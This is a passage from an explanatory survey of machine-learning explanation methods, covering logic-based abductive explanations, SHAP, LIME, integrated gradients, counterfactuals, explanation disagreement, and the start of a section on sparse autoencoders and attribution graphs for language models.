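Finding the shortest explanation is harder. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard even for a decision tree. For neural networks, the problem is in a class that computer scientists believe is even harder. Finding the smallest contrastive set takes polynomial time for a decision tree but is NP-hard for a neural network.

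### Neural networks since 2019

Marques-Silva writes that researchers first computed plain abductive explanations for neural networks in 2019, "with no observable improvements since then". In *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) ran the 2019 method and their own on the same networks, which directly tests that claim.

Their program also frees one feature at a time. Before it calls the solver, it calculates an interval for each unit, as the simplest verifiers do. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, the program can drop the feature without calling the solver. Otherwise, it uses the intervals to simplify the solver's constraints. Both methods return the same explanations. The times below are totals for all the inputs explained, measured on a laptop.

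| Dataset | Features | Network | Inputs explained | 2019 method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 6 layers of 6 units | 15 | 1.3 s | 1.8 s |
| Sonar | 60 | 8 layers of 12 | 21 | 161 s | 59 s |
| Digits | 64 | 6 layers of 12 | 180 | 3,505 s | 376 s |
| MNIST | 784 | 4 layers of 8 | 20 | 1,456 s | 2,444 s |
| MNIST | 784 | 6 layers of 8 | 20 | 9,171 s | 2,513 s |

The new method was faster on six of the fourteen networks and slower on the other eight, most of which were small. Its largest reduction in time was 89%, on the Digits network. On the largest MNIST network, it cut the average time to explain one handwritten digit from almost eight minutes to about two.

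Speed has therefore improved somewhat, and Marques-Silva's claim is too strong on that point. He is right about scale, because none of these networks has more than 100 units. The method might still have room to improve. On the largest MNIST network, the solver took only 0.13 of the 2,513 seconds. Calculating intervals for so few units should take very little time, so much of the remainder may be overhead in the program. Gomes and colleagues also used the loosest kind of bound and left tighter ones for future work.

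### Explanations that hold only near the input

Another way to handle larger networks is to weaken the guarantee. A distance-restricted explanation covers only inputs close to the original, for example those with |xᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i. For an image, each step of the deletion algorithm then becomes a local robustness query with some pixels fixed, which any neural-network verifier can answer. VeriX uses Marabou, the successor to the solver Reluplex, for these queries, and SwiftXplain checks several groups of features in parallel. Kolárik and colleagues report that VeriX's explanations contain fewer pixels than those of SHAP and of the rule-finding tool Anchors, but take much longer to compute.

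This lets explainers use advances in verification, though an explanation needs many queries, whereas a robustness proof needs one. VGGNet-16, the largest network in the 2025 verification competition, takes images of about 50,000 pixels. At one second per query, a pixel-by-pixel explanation would take about 14 hours. The program can set a time limit and keep any pixel for which the verifier doesn't finish. The resulting set is still sufficient within the chosen distance, but it may include unnecessary pixels.

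If the verifier can prove that no change of up to ε alters the prediction, the program can free every pixel and the explanation is the empty set. A distance-restricted explanation is therefore informative only when ε is large enough for some change to alter the prediction, but a larger ε usually makes the verifier's task harder.

### Explanations from a sample

A sample-based explanation only has to hold for every input in a dataset, rather than every possible input. To check a set of features, the program looks for a row with the same values for those features but a different prediction. It doesn't need the model's weights, so this works for any model, including a large neural network.

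A sample-based explanation can be wrong because the dataset may lack the rows that would disprove it. Suppose everyone in the bank's dataset has a clean record or a guarantor. A sample-based explainer would then report {income} as sufficient for applicant A's approval, because no row contradicts it. But the model would refuse an applicant with a steady income, a past default and no guarantor. Marques-Silva, whose group also works on sample-based explanations, acknowledges that they have drawbacks.

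### Explanations that are too long

Suppose a model approves anyone who answers yes to at least 60 of 100 questions, and an applicant answers yes to 70. Each abductive explanation of the approval then lists 60 of the 70 yes answers, which makes about 400 billion possible explanations. Each is correct, but none would help the applicant much.

Bassan and colleagues describe this as a common criticism: strict guarantees can make explanations excessively large or uninformative. Researchers have responded with probabilistic explanations, which require only that the prediction stay the same with probability at least δ:

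Pr( κ(z) = κ(v) given that zᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X ) ≥ δ

If all eight combinations of answers in the loan model are equally likely, three quarters of applicants with a steady income get a loan. So {income} is an explanation of A's approval for δ = 0.75 but not for δ = 0.9.

These explanations are shorter but harder to compute, because adding a true fact can reduce the probability. For applicant B, fixing the steady income gives a 3/4 probability of approval. Fixing the lack of a guarantor as well reduces it to 1/2, since approval then depends entirely on the clean record. A single pass of the deletion algorithm therefore no longer guarantees a minimal explanation. Bassan and colleagues report that finding a minimal probabilistic explanation is NP-hard even for decision trees, for which the task is easy under the strict definition.

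They prove that the task becomes easier if the probability is an average over all applicants. In the loan model, steady income alone scores 0.81 on this measure. If the average is over a fixed dataset, a program can find a set from which no feature can be removed in polynomial time, for any model it can query, including a neural network. Such a global explanation could help a regulator who wants to know which features matter overall, but it doesn't explain why the model refused a particular person.

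### Explanations that are too narrow

With numerical features, an abductive explanation fixes exact values. It might guarantee approval for anyone with an income of exactly 3,412 euros a month and debts of exactly 950, which covers almost nobody else. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) replaces exact values with ranges. Its program widens each range as far as it can while the solver still proves that the prediction stays the same. Widening one feature fully can leave little room for the next, so a second version holds back some features at first. On 12 datasets, the second version covered up to 72.60% more cases than the first and took 55.65% longer.

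Ranges still treat each feature separately. Kolárik and colleagues present SpEXplAIn, which can also find conditions that combine features. In their example, a small network has three input features between 0 and 4, and the input to be explained has x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3. The abductive explanation fixes both values, a range explanation allows x₁ ≥ 1 and x₃ ≥ 3, and the combined condition requires only x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4. All three are correct, and each covers more inputs than the one before. However, they acknowledge that a condition on a weighted sum of 13 medical measurements is much harder to read than a list of ranges. They tested the tool on networks with one hidden layer of 50 or 200 units, and found that it handles many input features better than VeriX does, but many hidden layers worse.

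An abductive explanation also guarantees only the predicted class, not the model's confidence in it. The model may be 95% confident about one applicant and 51% confident about another whom the same explanation covers. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) adds a minimum confidence to the guarantee for boosted trees. These models convert a total score S into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−S)), so to guarantee 90% confidence, the solver must prove S ≥ 2.2 instead of S ≥ 0. In the paper's experiments, ordinary explanations often guaranteed much less confidence than the model had in the original case. Adding the requirement made explanations only modestly longer.

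### Inputs that cannot occur

The strict definition covers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. An explanation may therefore have to include an extra feature only to rule out impossible cases.

Anchors, an explanation tool, queries a model on samples and returns a set of conditions meant to settle the prediction. Marques-Silva reports a test in which a solver checked Anchors' explanations of boosted trees and found counterexamples to 99.7% of them on a German credit dataset, 80.5% on census data and 3.0% on a lending dataset. He acknowledges that the test could be criticised for treating all inputs as possible, and notes that results were less negative on average when researchers took account of relationships between the features. Anchors also aims for rules that hold with high probability, so a single counterexample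 does not show that a rule missed that aim.

The remedy is to add constraints that describe which inputs are possible. The solver then ignores counterexamples that break them, and explanations can become shorter. For example, the bank might never accept an application from someone with a past default and no guarantor. With that constraint, {income} is sufficient for A's approval. The sample-based explainer gave the same answer, but because of a gap in the data rather than a rule of the bank. Somebody has to write such constraints or infer them from data. If a branch accepts applications that break the bank's rule, the explanation is wrong for those applicants.

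### Choosing between correct explanations

Applicant A could receive either of two correct explanations, depending only on the order in which the program freed the features. If a model would approve someone on either of two grounds, and one would embarrass the lender, a lender running the program can choose an order that keeps that ground out of the explanation. The applicant would then get a correct explanation that is misleading about the model.

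One solution is to report how features appear across all the explanations. Marques-Silva calls a feature necessary if it occurs in every abductive explanation and relevant if it occurs in at least one. For A, income is necessary and the other two features are relevant. The result doesn't depend on order, but it can take far more computation than finding one explanation.

Alternatively, users can say which explanations they prefer. Arenas and colleagues argue that no single kind of explanation is best for all users and models, and define ExplAIner, a language for queries about models with yes/no features. A related language, Opt-FOIL, lets a user specify a condition and a preference, such as the fewest features or the smallest change to the input. Arenas and colleagues prove that a program can find a best answer with a manageable number of SAT-solver calls if it can quickly check whether a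 partly specified input always leads to the same prediction. Decision trees allow this quick check, but for neural networks the check is hard.

A preference order makes explicit which explanations are favoured, but someone still has to choose the order. A bank and a refused applicant may well prefer different explanations.

### Are readable models enough?

Cynthia Rudin would avoid these difficulties by not using opaque models for important decisions. She argued in 2019 that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. She also argued that readable models are often just as accurate on data with meaningful features. In one of her examples, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use.

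Her first argument, like Jacovi and Goldberg's doubt about perfect faithfulness, applies to approximations and not to abductive explanations. Her second argument is about accuracy, and logic-based explanations do not answer it.

Marques-Silva challenges the idea that readable models need no further explanation. The path an applicant takes through a decision tree, which is the natural explanation of the prediction, can contain conditions that the prediction doesn't need. Suppose the loan model is a tree that first checks for past defaults, then checks for a guarantor if there was a default, and finally checks income. For an applicant with a past default, a guarantor and a steady income, the path would include the default among the reasons for approval, whereas the abductive explanation is just {income, guarantor}.

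His own example is a tree with five yes/no features that computes

x₁ OR ((x₂ OR x₃) AND (x₄ OR x₅))

In one decision tree, six of the eight paths contain at least one unnecessary condition, even though the tree came from an algorithm that minimises errors and size. One path tests all five features, although x₃ = 1 and x₅ = 1 are enough to guarantee the result. A reported proof shows that a path may test every feature, however many there are, when one would be enough.

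Decision lists, which are sequences of "if … else if …" rules, have a more serious problem. A rule applies only when all the earlier ones have failed, so its own conditions may not guarantee the prediction. A reader who explains the prediction by quoting only that rule can therefore be wrong.

Marques-Silva concludes in his 2026 overview that proposals to use interpretable models have been "largely discredited", but that goes further than this evidence. He equates interpretability with short explanations that contain nothing unnecessary, a definition Rudin need not accept. He also concedes that redundant conditions don't make an explanation incorrect. A person can still inspect a small tree as a whole, which nobody can do with a neural network. And a program can remove the unnecessary conditions from a tree's paths in polynomial time, so the models Rudin recommends are among those where logic-based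 explanations work best. A lender could reasonably use such a model together with logic-based explanations.

### How mature are logic-based explainers?

1. Does the output carry a guarantee? Yes. A plain abductive explanation covers every input in the stated ranges, though it guarantees only the predicted class. Distance-restricted, sample-based and probabilistic explanations guarantee less.

2. What is the largest model handled? For trees, the explainers can handle ensembles of the kind people use in practice. For neural networks, Gomes and colleagues' plain explanations stop below 100 units. Distance-restricted explanations can go as far as a verifier can answer hundreds or thousands of queries about one input.

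3. Is there maintained software that outsiders have tested? Only in part. PyXAI, from a French research group, explains decision trees, random forests and boosted trees, and XReason explains boosted trees. Both are public, as is SpEXplAIn, while the 2026 work on ExplAIner is theoretical. This is research software whose upkeep depends on small groups, and neither Marques-Silva nor Kolárik and colleagues mention a shared competition like VNN-COMP. Outside checks can be worthwhile: Marques-Silva and his co-authors reported bugs in PyXAI in 2025.

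4. Is use on a deployed system documented? Marques-Silva's overview identifies no operator that relies on a logic-based explainer, and the experiments of Gomes, Rocha Filho and their colleagues used research datasets.

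## What do feature scores such as SHAP and LIME tell a user?

Feature scores estimate how much each feature raised or lowered one output, compared with the model's outputs for some set of other inputs. Unlike an abductive explanation, they do not establish which features were enough to produce the output. The best-known methods, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, make the comparison differently, so they can give different scores for the same prediction.

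### LIME: a simple formula that holds nearby

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. The program makes many altered copies of one input, queries the model on each, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It then fits a linear formula to the weighted results and reports the coefficients as scores. As Slack, Hilgard and colleagues explain in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), LIME looks for the linear formula g that minimises

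Σ π(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the model, the sum runs over the altered copies x′, and π(x′) is the weight of each copy. The term Ω(g) penalises the use of many features, which keeps the formula short enough to read.

Applicant B in the loan example has a steady income, no past default and no guarantor. Only eight applicants are possible, so the program can use them all. If each answer that differs from B's divides an applicant's weight by three, and there is no penalty, the best formula gives +0.81 to B's income, +0.56 to the clean record and −0.19 to the lack of a guarantor. The formula is an approximation, and returns 0.91 for B where the model returns 1.

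The scores depend on the width, which sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. If all eight applicants count equally, the scores are 0.75, 0.25 and −0.25. If nearly all the weight is on B's closest neighbours, the scores approach 1, 1 and 0. No theory determines the right width. Slack and colleagues note that LIME sets its distance measure and penalty heuristically, and its default width depends only on the number of features.

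### SHAP: an average over every order

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee released SHAP in 2017. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. In SHAP the participants are the features, and the value v(S) of a set of features S is the model's average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the others vary. With m features in total, the score of feature i is

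φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! · (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ) · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The bracket is the change in the average output when feature i joins the set. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

For B, suppose all eight combinations of answers are equally likely. The model approves three of the eight, so the average output starts at 3/8. Fixing B's steady income raises it to 3/4, and fixing the clean record as well raises it to 1. Fixing the lack of a guarantor then changes nothing. That is one order, and there are five others:

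| Order in which features are fixed | Income | No default | No guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, default, guarantor | +3/8 | +1/4 | 0 |
| Income, guarantor, default | +3/8 | +1/2 | −1/4 |
| Default, income, guarantor | +1/2 | +1/8 | 0 |
| Default, guarantor, income | +1/2 | +1/8 | 0 |
| Guarantor, income, default | +1/4 | +1/2 | −1/8 |
| Guarantor, default, income | +1/2 | +1/4 | −1/8 |
| **Average (the SHAP score)** | **5/12** | **7/24** | **−1/12** |

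The three scores add up to 5/8, which is the difference between B's output of 1 and the average of 3/8. Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that always adds up this way, treats interchangeable participants equally, gives zero to a participant who never changes the value of any set, and adds each participant's scores when two games are added together.

An exact calculation needs the value of every set of features, and each added feature doubles the number of sets, so the software usually samples instead. Fast exact methods exist for linear models and decision trees, and researchers are still extending the exact methods. *QuadraSHAP* (2026), for example, presents a fast parallel method for "product games", in which a set's value is a product of one factor per feature. The user can make the method's error as small as needed.

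### Integrated gradients: adding up slopes along a path

A neural network's gradient is an obvious candidate for a score, but it can miss features that matter. The loan network computes

score = s − max(0, 1 − d − g)

Applicant A has a steady income (s), no past default (d) and a guarantor (g), so the expression inside the brackets is −1 and the unit outputs zero. A small change in d or g leaves the output at zero. The gradient at A is therefore 1 for income and 0 for the other two, although A would be refused the loan with a past default and no guarantor.

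Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed integrated gradients in 2017 to deal with this. The method starts from a chosen baseline input x⁰, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x⁰ + t(x − x⁰) ) dt

The unit is active for the first half of the path from a baseline of three zeros to A, and inactive for the second half. The scores are 1 for income and 1/2 each for the clean record and the guarantor. They add up to 2, the rise from the baseline's score of −1 to A's score of 1. In practice, the software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. The method needs the gradients, so a user who can only submit queries cannot run it.

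### Who uses these tools

The open-source SHAP library contains separate programs for linear models, trees and models it can only query. Meta's Captum provides integrated gradients and related methods for networks built in PyTorch. Microsoft's InterpretML offers LIME and SHAP alongside models that people can read directly. The newer shapiq library also computes scores for interactions between features.

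SHAP is by far the most popular method. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls Shapley values the de facto standard for tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as loan records). *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* quotes SHAP's defenders as saying that the 2017 SHAP paper had been cited more than 34,000 times by May 2025.

In a typical use of SHAP, *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (September 2026) trained three kinds of model and computed SHAP scores for every case in the test set. It then averaged the absolute values for each feature and combined the three resulting rankings into one. Averaging absolute values gives a global ranking but discards the direction of each effect. A feature that strongly raises the prediction in half the cases and strongly lowers it in the other half ranks near the top, with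 no sign that its effect varies.

### The dispute over Shapley values

B's lack of a guarantor has a score of −1/12, but it is irrelevant in the logic-based sense because it appears in no abductive explanation of B's approval.

Joao Marques-Silva and his co-authors call a score misleading if it is non-zero for an irrelevant feature or zero for a relevant one. They have constructed worse cases than B's. One model has two yes/no features and these outputs:

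| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input in the last row, x₁ = 1 alone guarantees the output, so changing x₂ makes no difference while x₁ stays at 1. SHAP's definition nevertheless gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 0.25. The average output over all four rows is 0.75. Fixing x₁ first raises the average to 1, a gain of 0.25. Fixing x₂ first raises it to 1.25, and then fixing x₁ lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. SHAP averages the effect of fixing x₁ over these two orders, so the gain and loss cancel and x₁ scores 0.

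A defender of SHAP can reply that the scores correctly measure something else, namely each feature's effect on the average output, and that this average depends on inputs very different from the one being explained. Lacking a guarantor makes approval less likely for applicants in general, and B's score of −1/12 reflects that. Shapley's rule about zero scores doesn't support the critics either, because it applies only to features that never change any average, and the guarantor changes some.

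That defence works for the arithmetic, but less well for how people have promoted the scores. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) quotes a 2010 paper by Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko that introduced this use of Shapley values. They wrote that any effect a feature has on the classifier's output will show up in its score, but x₁ affects the output and has a score of 0.

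How often this happens depends on how one counts. Marques-Silva reports results for all 65,536 possible functions of four yes/no variables. In 99.67% of them, at least one irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score for at least one of the function's 16 inputs. In 61.72%, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for some input, and in 1.90%, an irrelevant feature has the highest score of all for some input. This last error is the most serious, and it occurs in 1,664 of the roughly one million pairs of function and input, or about 0.16%. Most of the functions also look nothing like a model trained on loan records.

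SHAP's defenders also point to discoveries researchers have made with it. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* responds that popularity cannot establish rigour, and calls for a reassessment of the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. Reassessment seems reasonable where a conclusion depended on the scores alone. Where a laboratory experiment later confirmed that a high-scoring feature mattered, the conclusion rests on the experiment, so a flaw in the score does not undermine it.

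### nuSHAP

The critics do not want to abandon Shapley's formula. They blame the value v(S) that SHAP puts into it, and propose another:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

For B, only sets that contain both income and the clean record have the value 1. Income completes such a set in half of all orders, and the clean record does in the other half. Each therefore scores 1/2, and the guarantor, which is irrelevant, scores 0. For A, who also has a guarantor, income scores 2/3 and the other two features score 1/6 each. These three scores summarise all of A's abductive explanations.

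The new scores, however, are never negative, so they cannot show that a feature counted against an applicant. They also don't reflect the size of an effect. If a model outputs a risk between 0 and 100, the user has to decide how large a change counts as a different prediction, and all changes above that threshold count the same.

In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) built this definition into nuSHAP, a program that estimates the scores. It draws random orders of the features and records which feature completes a sufficient set in each. With enough orders, the estimate has a chosen probability of being within a chosen error of the true score. In the paper, the error is set at 0.0015 and the probability at 98.5%.

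Checking sufficiency with a solver would take too long, because each estimate needs a very large number of checks. nuSHAP therefore checks sufficiency against a sample of inputs, so a feature that scores zero may still matter for inputs outside the sample.

The researchers compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using the same samples for both tools. They measured overlap among the top five features, giving most weight to the first few places. The score averaged 0.84 on the iris flower data, 0.37 on census data, 0.05 on insurance data and 0.0 on handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools.

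The figures do not support such a strong conclusion. With the stated settings, the usual formula for this measure scores two identical top-five rankings at 0.97 rather than 1, because it stops counting after fifth place. For iris, which has only four features, the maximum is 0.94. These maximums are also the highest values in the published results, so the two tools probably agreed completely on some inputs, although the paper notes that no score reached 1. Small disagreements also lower the score sharply, to 0.47 if only the top two features are swapped.

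The disagreement on the larger datasets does not show which tool is wrong. For the digits, nuSHAP had about 2,900 sample images with 784 pixels each. With so few images for that many pixels, fixing a few pixels may rule out every differently classified image in the sample without guaranteeing how the model classifies other images. nuSHAP was faster on the digits, at 49 seconds per image against 281 for SHAP, but it reused a sample that SHAP had already drawn. In July 2026, Marques-Silva described nuSHAP as still a prototype.

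### Compared with whom?

SHAP's average needs a set of inputs to average over, called the background. As *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* puts it, the choice of background produces a whole family of Shapley values. Here are B's scores for four choices:

| Background | Income | No default | No guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight possible applicants | 5/12 | 7/24 | −1/12 |
| Someone with none of the three | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
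| Someone with only a guarantor | 5/6 | 1/3 | −1/6 |
| Applicant A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row is a correct set of Shapley values. The last row is all zeros because the model approves both A and B, so there is no difference to explain. A lender that reports scores without naming the background hasn't told the user what the scores are measured against.

Integrated gradients have the same difficulty with the baseline. For images, the baseline is often a black picture. Every pixel that is black in the actual image then equals its baseline value and gets a score of zero, even if the network recognises the object by its dark parts.

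When features are correlated, another choice is whether to vary them independently. Suppose half of all applicants have a steady income, and the same half have a company pension. A model approves applicants based on income alone. To score the features for an approved applicant, the software can vary income and pension independently. Income then gets a score of 1/2 and the pension gets 0, which correctly reflects that the model uses only income. But this calculation includes people with a pension and no steady income, who don't appear in the data.

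Alternatively, the software can use only combinations of feature values that occur. The pension then determines the model's output as well as the income does, so each feature gets 1/4. A user could wrongly conclude that the model uses the pension. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* describes this as a tension between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". Someone checking whether a lender's model uses a forbidden feature needs scores that are true to the model, but scores that are true to the data may be more informative about whether the decisions track that feature through a substitute.

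### When the methods disagree

These choices matter in practice because people run several methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. By disagreement, the interviewees meant that methods picked different top features, ranked features in a different order or gave the same feature opposite signs. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

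The researchers then measured disagreement between six methods (LIME, a version of SHAP that only needs to query the model, integrated gradients and three other gradient methods). The models included a neural network trained on data about defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the seven features were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. The methods agreed more on which features belonged in the top five, but two random picks of five from the seven would share 71% of their features on average.

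Disagreement was worse for a network that sorted news articles by topic. In most comparisons, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words had the same rank in both explanations. For images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.90) when both scored large patches of the picture, but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Some disagreement is expected because the methods compute different quantities, but a user who sees only a bar chart labelled "feature importance" can't tell that they do.

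In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners chose between conflicting explanations. They picked SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. Their reasons included the theory behind a method, its publication date, and whether the scores matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours the more plausible explanation, which may not be the more faithful one. The paper also reports that 86% had no principled way to resolve disagreements in their own work, but this figure is based on only 14 people. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fitted the model.

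*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that feature-scoring methods disagree less when explaining them. This makes the scores less confusing, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Models that hide their bias

LIME and SHAP query the model on altered inputs, many of which look artificial. Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this. They built models that based their decisions only on race or sex for realistic inputs, and on a harmless feature for inputs that looked like an explainer's altered copies. Each model contained a second classifier to distinguish the two kinds of input.

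The tests used data about defendants, US communities and German loan applicants. LIME ranked the harmless feature first for every test case in the first two datasets and for 91% of the loan applicants. The deception worked less well against SHAP. With one harmless feature, it removed the sensitive feature from first place in 84% to 100% of cases, and with two, in about 70%. The models built to fool SHAP also made the same decision as the openly biased model in only 75% to 91% of cases.

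This attack matters most to outside auditors who can only submit queries. An auditor with the full model could find the second classifier, and an auditor who compared real decisions across groups could detect the bias without any explainer. In the experiments, the deception failed when the second classifier could not reliably recognise the altered inputs, so an explainer that produced more realistic inputs would be harder to fool. But producing them requires a good model of the data, which brings back the problem of correlated features. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a way to resist the attack.

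### A theorem about what scores cannot show

Users can draw wrong conclusions from the scores even when the developer is honest and the calculation is exact. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim (PNAS, 2024), proves this for methods with two properties. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline or average output, and the scores for a sum of two models must equal the sum of the two models' scores. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorems also assume a class of models, such as neural networks, that is flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere.

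Under those assumptions, a user who relies on the scores to infer how the model behaves near an input may do no better than by guessing. For example, two models with a single feature, x, might both output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The first model's output rises steadily, while the second's climbs to 2 halfway and then falls back to 1. With x = 0 as the baseline, the score at x = 1 is 1 for both models, because it must equal the total difference in output. But a small increase in x at that point raises the first model's output and, if the trend continues, lowers the second's, so a user cannot tell from the score which model they have.

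The theorems are worst-case results. They prove that such models exist in the class but don't show how often training produces one. They also don't apply directly to LIME, whose scores need not add up. A smooth model with few features may well behave as its scores suggest. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model about that. For example, to find out whether a slightly higher income would help an applicant, the bank can resubmit the application with the higher income.

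### Tools that search for a different outcome

Counterfactual tools automate that approach. They search for an input x′ that is as close as possible to the applicant's input x and gets the desired output:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = the desired output

DiCE, an open-source library that began at Microsoft, returns several alternative sets of feature changes that would alter a model's prediction, so the user can choose among them. The user has to mark which features can change, because the search might otherwise produce an impossible change, such as removing a past default from a refused loan applicant's record.

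A single query confirms that the altered application succeeds. Unlike a contrastive explanation, a counterfactual also gives the new feature values. But most of these tools can miss a smaller change, and a failed search does not prove that no change would work. The advice may also no longer work if the bank retrains the model before the applicant returns.

### How mature are feature-scoring tools?

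1. Does the output carry a guarantee? Only about the arithmetic. Exact Shapley values add up correctly for the chosen background, and sampling methods can bound their error. Neither guarantees that changing a high-scoring feature would change the prediction. LIME's scores carry no guarantee, and nuSHAP's holds for its sample.

2. What is the largest model handled? Tools that only need queries have no fixed limit on the size of the model, and the cost depends mainly on the number of features and the time per query. Krishna and colleagues applied all six methods to ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, though LIME and SHAP scored patches of the image and not single pixels.

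3. Is there maintained software that outsiders have tested? Yes. This is the most widely used software of the five kinds, and several independent groups have tested it. They found serious problems. There is no equivalent of the verifiers' competition, because researchers do not agree on what the correct scores would be.

4. Is use on a deployed system documented? In part. The data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed used these tools in their daily work, and explained models to customers and managers with them. That is better evidence of commercial use than exists for verifiers or logic-based explainers, but the interviews are anonymous and describe no particular system whose operator relies on the scores.

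## How much can tools read from inside a large language model?

Tools that look inside a large language model can identify some of the concepts it is using and, on some prompts, trace some of the steps from question to answer. None can certify that its account is complete. These tools are useful because verifiers cannot yet handle models this large, and a score for each word of a prompt doesn't show how the model combined the words.

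A language model divides text into tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts one token at a time. At each token position it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer updates. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist of neurons, process each position separately.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

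An obvious way to interpret a neuron is to collect the texts that activate it most and look for what they share. This often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several of them.

Suppose a model has two neurons and represents three concepts. Legal text activates the neurons in the proportions (1, 0), football (0, 1) and DNA (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron responds to both law and DNA, so it has no single meaning. Each concept still has its own direction in the space of activations, and this direction is called an internal feature.

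With three directions in two dimensions, activations are ambiguous. The activations (3, 4) could come from DNA at strength 5, or from law at strength 3 and football at strength 4. If most texts involve few concepts, DNA alone is the better guess.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to make such guesses. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues give its standard form in *SAEBench* (2025):

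h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The encoder turns the activations x into a longer list h, with one number for each internal feature in a dictionary. The decoder rebuilds x by multiplying each of the dictionary's directions by its number in h and adding the results. The first term of the loss measures the rebuilding error. The second term adds up the numbers in h, which pushes training towards explanations that use few internal features. λ sets the strength of this effect.

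In the example, both readings rebuild (3, 4) exactly. The penalty is 5λ for DNA alone and 7λ for law and football, so the loss is lower for DNA, which is the wrong answer if the text was about a football club's lawsuit.

Real dictionaries are much larger. A common one for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 73,728 internal features for 2,304 activations. Early work in 2023 found internal features for DNA sequences and legal terms in small transformers, and developers later trained autoencoders on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

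The penalty can also distort the dictionary. Text about a pig should activate internal features for both "pig" and "mammal", but the autoencoder incurs a lower penalty if it learns "pig" and "mammal except pig". This effect is called feature absorption. Karvonen and colleagues describe how it could produce an internal feature for words starting with S that misses 5% of them for no apparent reason.

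### Labels written by another model

Researchers use a language model to describe internal features because 70,000 are too many to name by hand. The model receives passages that activate a feature and proposes a description. A judge model then uses the description to predict which passages in a new set will activate the feature. The set includes random passages as controls, and the description's score is the share of correct predictions.

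A high score means that the label predicts when the internal feature is active. It doesn't show that the feature affects the output, and a different label might fit better. Arithmetic allows a stricter check, because researchers can run a model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a feature that they had labelled "the sum ends in 5" after reading examples, but that was actually active when the model added a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Researchers can't check a feature labelled "harmful request" as exhaustively.

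### Attribution graphs

Labels alone don't show how one concept leads to another. Ameisen and colleagues therefore built a replacement model, in which labelled internal features do the work of the MLP neurons. They trained a network called a cross-layer transcoder to predict the output of each MLP layer:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

ŷ(ℓ) = sum over layers k ≤ ℓ of W_dec(k→ℓ) · a(k)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) lists the feature activations at that layer, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted output of the layer's MLP. JumpReLU outputs zero below a learned threshold. An autoencoder reconstructs its own input, while a transcoder reproduces the MLPs' outputs from their inputs.

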